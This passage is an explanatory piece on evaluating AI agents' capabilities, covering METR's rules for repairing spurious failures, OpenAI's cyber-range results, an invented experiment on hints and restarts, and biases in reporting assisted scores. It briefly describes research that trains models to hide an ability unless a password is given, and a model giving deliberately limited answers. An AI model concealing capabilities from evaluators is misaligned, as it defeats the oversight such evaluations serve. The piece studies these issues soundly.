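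OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company then added network scenarios in August 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the company's threshold on the larger set, though it left some scenarios unsolved. Ten months earlier, the best models had needed code. The card also reports a test on weaknesses in web applications. Evaluators can give the model either a general description of the task or a description of the weakness itself. OpenAI used the general description and withheld the applications' source code, so GPT-5.3-Codex's 90% score measures finding the weaknesses as well as exploiting them.

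### Which failures evaluators may repair

Evaluators also step in to remove failures that they think have little to do with ability. If a spurious failure occurs in the final test, METR's 2024 guidelines let them fix the cause and run the task again, patch over the failure and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. A patch is a correction, since it repairs the run while keeping the model's earlier work.

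The guidelines count a bad habit as spurious only if an attentive person without expertise in the subject could spot and correct the mistake, GPT-4 could learn to recognize it, and it keeps recurring in the same direction. Submitting an answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left counts as spurious, as does not knowing a fact that evaluators could put in every prompt, such as today's date. But failing for lack of a hint that applies to only one task counts as a real failure.

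METR calls its third category of failures "tradeoffs". For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. That is easy to fix on one task, but the fix could make the agent careless on another.

METR acknowledges that evaluators will overestimate the model if they wrongly call a failure spurious, and underestimate it if they miss a failure that was easy to fix. It recommends that an outsider read the transcripts and check how the evaluators classified each failed run. It also bars evaluators from lowering the total score through their choice of which runs to exclude or repeat. This is a sensible precaution when a developer might want its model to look harmless. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with their work is more worried about overestimating it, and shouldn't treat a score with repaired failures as a forecast of how the model will perform.

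Similarly, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. On one set of biology questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, which OpenAI says explains an apparent dip in the model's score.

METR called its recommendations reasoned guesses because it had not tested whether its types of failure behave as expected. UK AISI's protocol is meant to make such tests more rigorous. Before trying a new prompt or tool, researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot. They also keep test material from leaking into the work and report failed attempts as well as successful ones.

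Elicitation can change a score a great deal. UK AISI cites research estimating that the gains from such techniques are equivalent to those from 5 to 20 times more training compute. Phuong reported that a few weeks of elicitation raised Google DeepMind's scores by about 30%, compared with a rise of about 20% in most scores between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

To test elicitation methods, researchers need a model whose abilities they already know. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) trains models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then tries to bring the ability out without the password. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best. A model that ignores every message from a helper may therefore still have the ability. In an ordinary model, though, nobody knows beforehand whether the ability is there, and fine-tuning may teach it instead of revealing it.

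### Forty failed runs, continued in five ways

An invented experiment shows how the different kinds of help can be used together. Two models each produce 40 failed runs on 40 different problems. A reviewer marks the first wrong step in each run, and the researchers cut the trace just after it. They then continue each run once in each of four ways: with no message, with "check your work", with a message that says where the error is, and with a message that gives the right step. For a fifth comparison, they restart from the question alone. These are the invented results:

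| Condition | Model A, right out of 40 | Model B, right out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 6 | 6 |
| Restarted | 18 | 7 |
| Told only to check | 22 | 7 |
| Told where the error is | 27 | 10 |
| Given the right step | 30 | 30 |

Six runs succeed with no help, even though all 40 failed the first time, so the fair baseline is 6, not 0.

Both models gain 24 successes when they receive the right step, so an experiment with only the first and last rows would find no difference between them. Model A gains 16 successes from "check your work" alone and often succeeds when restarted without the bad prefix, both of which suggest an elicitation gap. The difference between its 22 successes with the message and 18 with restarts could be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the message works better than restarting.

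Restarting Model B or giving it a general warning barely helps, and telling it where the error is adds only three more successes. Giving it the correct step adds twenty more. This suggests that Model B lacks the knowledge or skill for that step, although it can usually do the rest of the problem.

Even this conclusion needs a further test. The researchers could ask Model B for the step alone, as Li and colleagues did with their models. If it answers correctly, its problem is recognizing when the step is needed. That would look more like poor elicitation, and a general prompt that lists useful methods might help.

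Whether the gain from telling a model where its error is counts as ability depends on how the model will be used. Model A can repair five more runs when someone points to the mistake, so it has the skill to fix them. But a model working alone also has to find the mistake. Those five runs are arguably within its abilities if it will work with an expert reader, but they aren't if it will work unsupervised.

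Each model still fails ten runs when given the right step. It may have made a second mistake later, or it may have rejected the help. The researchers would have to read the transcripts to find out.

### Help that gives too much away, and lucky restarts

What we can infer from Model A's results depends on what the helper wrote. A supposedly general message may reveal more than the evaluator intended. If evaluators send "check your work" only after a mistake, for instance, a model could learn to treat the message as proof that it is wrong. An expert who writes each hint by hand may also describe the solution while meaning only to point to the error.

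Researchers can detect some of this by logging the exact text and time of every intervention and asking the model to answer immediately afterward, as Li and Goyal did with long guidance. If that answer is right, the help probably contained most of the solution. Another control is a message that points to a sound step as though it were wrong. If this false pointer rescues 26 of Model A's runs, almost as many as the 27 rescued by the true one, then Model A benefits from a reason to reconsider, and knowing where the error is adds little. This control could also show whether a false pointer spoils runs that would have succeeded.

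The log should include interventions that nobody meant as help. The UK AI Security Institute's version of the Google DeepMind tasks requires a person to approve every action by default, mainly to prevent harm such as spam or deleted files. A refusal still gives the agent a hint to try something else, so an "unguided" run with five refusals has had some guidance.

Transcript review can catch leaks that the evaluators missed, but it is a lot of work. The UK AI Security Institute generates thousands of transcripts, according to its paper *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) expects evaluators to keep combining automated and human review. NIST's automated system spotted shortcuts more reliably when it had information about the intended solutions, including Cybench's solution scripts. Such information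 could also help a reviewer judge whether a hint gave the answer away.

A simpler problem with restarts is that one will succeed if the evaluator runs enough of them. A model that solves a problem one time in eight has a 66% chance of solving it at least once in eight restarts. An evaluator who restarts until something works, then compares the result with a single corrected run, will make restarting look much better than it is. An expert who tries several corrections and reports only the one that worked exaggerates the benefit of correction in the same way.

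The remedy is to give each condition the same number of attempts and a similar token budget, and to count every attempt. One continuation per run, as in the invented experiment, is enough to compare averages over 40 problems but gives little information about any single problem. To find out which runs a hint can correct, the researchers might need 10 or 20 continuations of each.

### Choosing which runs to stop

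Evaluators usually stop a run because it looks bad, and this can distort the results in either direction. Suppose half of a model's runs look bad and would succeed 20% of the time if left alone, while the other half look fine and succeed 80% of the time. An evaluator corrects all the bad-looking runs, and 50% of them then succeed. The corrected runs still do worse than the uncorrected ones, so a simple comparison makes the help seem harmful, although it raised their success rate by 30 percentage points.

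The timing can produce the opposite error. In the earlier restart example, the model's retraction raised its chance of success from 35% to 80%. An evaluator who steps in just after the model writes "Wait" may be correcting a run that has already recovered. If 80% of such runs would succeed without help, the correction may have done nothing.

Randomizing after the stop removes both errors. The evaluator chooses where to stop the model and writes a correction, and the software then randomly either sends it or lets the model continue without it. On average, the corrected and uncorrected runs were in the same condition when they stopped, so any difference beyond chance comes from the correction.

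However, the result applies only to the kind of point that this evaluator chooses. Someone who stops runs only when the repair looks easy will find that corrections work very well, but will learn little about the mistakes they passed over. To learn about runs in general, researchers need to choose the stopping points blind. They can use a rule, such as stopping every 2,000 tokens, or have the points chosen by a reader who doesn't know the final answer or which help the run will receive.

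It also helps to write the rule down before looking at any results. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance. Registering the rule lets readers check whether the evaluators stopped the runs they said they would.

The 40 runs in the invented experiment fail this test by design. The researchers knew that every run had ended in a wrong answer, and the reviewer had found the first mistake in each. That is a reasonable way to study why a model fails, but a person watching a live run would know neither of these things. They would also interrupt some runs that were going to succeed, and the experiment has no data on how many of those would then fail.

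### Reporting the help separately

Suppose Model A's 40 failures came from 100 problems, so it solved 60 alone. Adding the 30 runs it completed when given the right step brings the total to 90. Reporting that Model A can solve 90% of these problems would be misleading, because it needed someone who knew which answers were wrong and could supply the missing steps. Simply continuing the failed runs from the cut would have brought the total to 66, and restarting them, to 78. A fair report would give all four figures and describe what help, if any, each involved.

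In OpenAI's network tests, o3 and o4-mini could not complete either scenario without being given code, so the company concluded that they did not pose a high risk of autonomous attacks. The score without help is the relevant one for judging autonomy, but it is much weaker evidence of what the models could do for a skilled attacker who writes the difficult part of the code and leaves the rest to the agent.

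An unassisted score can also understate the risk when people use a model repeatedly and keep its progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out how much can be concluded about such use from a record of only failures. It assumes a task with milestones that an agent must pass in order. In one case, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning. In the other, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, as it might when a user stops a run, discards the bad part and continues from the good part.

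Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent has a 5% chance of reaching the next one on each attempt. With 40 attempts in total, it completes the task about 0.02% of the time if every failure sends it back to the start. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes, and the chance is about 14%.

The difference is also large when evaluators don't know the true chances. In the researchers' example, an agent fails all ten tests at each of four milestones. If failures erase all progress, evaluators can be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they can conclude the same for only 10 attempts.

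Even that limit assumes that nothing in real use raises the agent's chance of reaching a milestone above its level in the tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues allow for user guidance only on this condition, which cannot be checked from the tests. A useful correction would violate the condition by making the next step more likely to succeed. To set a limit that covers people correcting the agent as it works, evaluators would need to test the agent with that kind of help.
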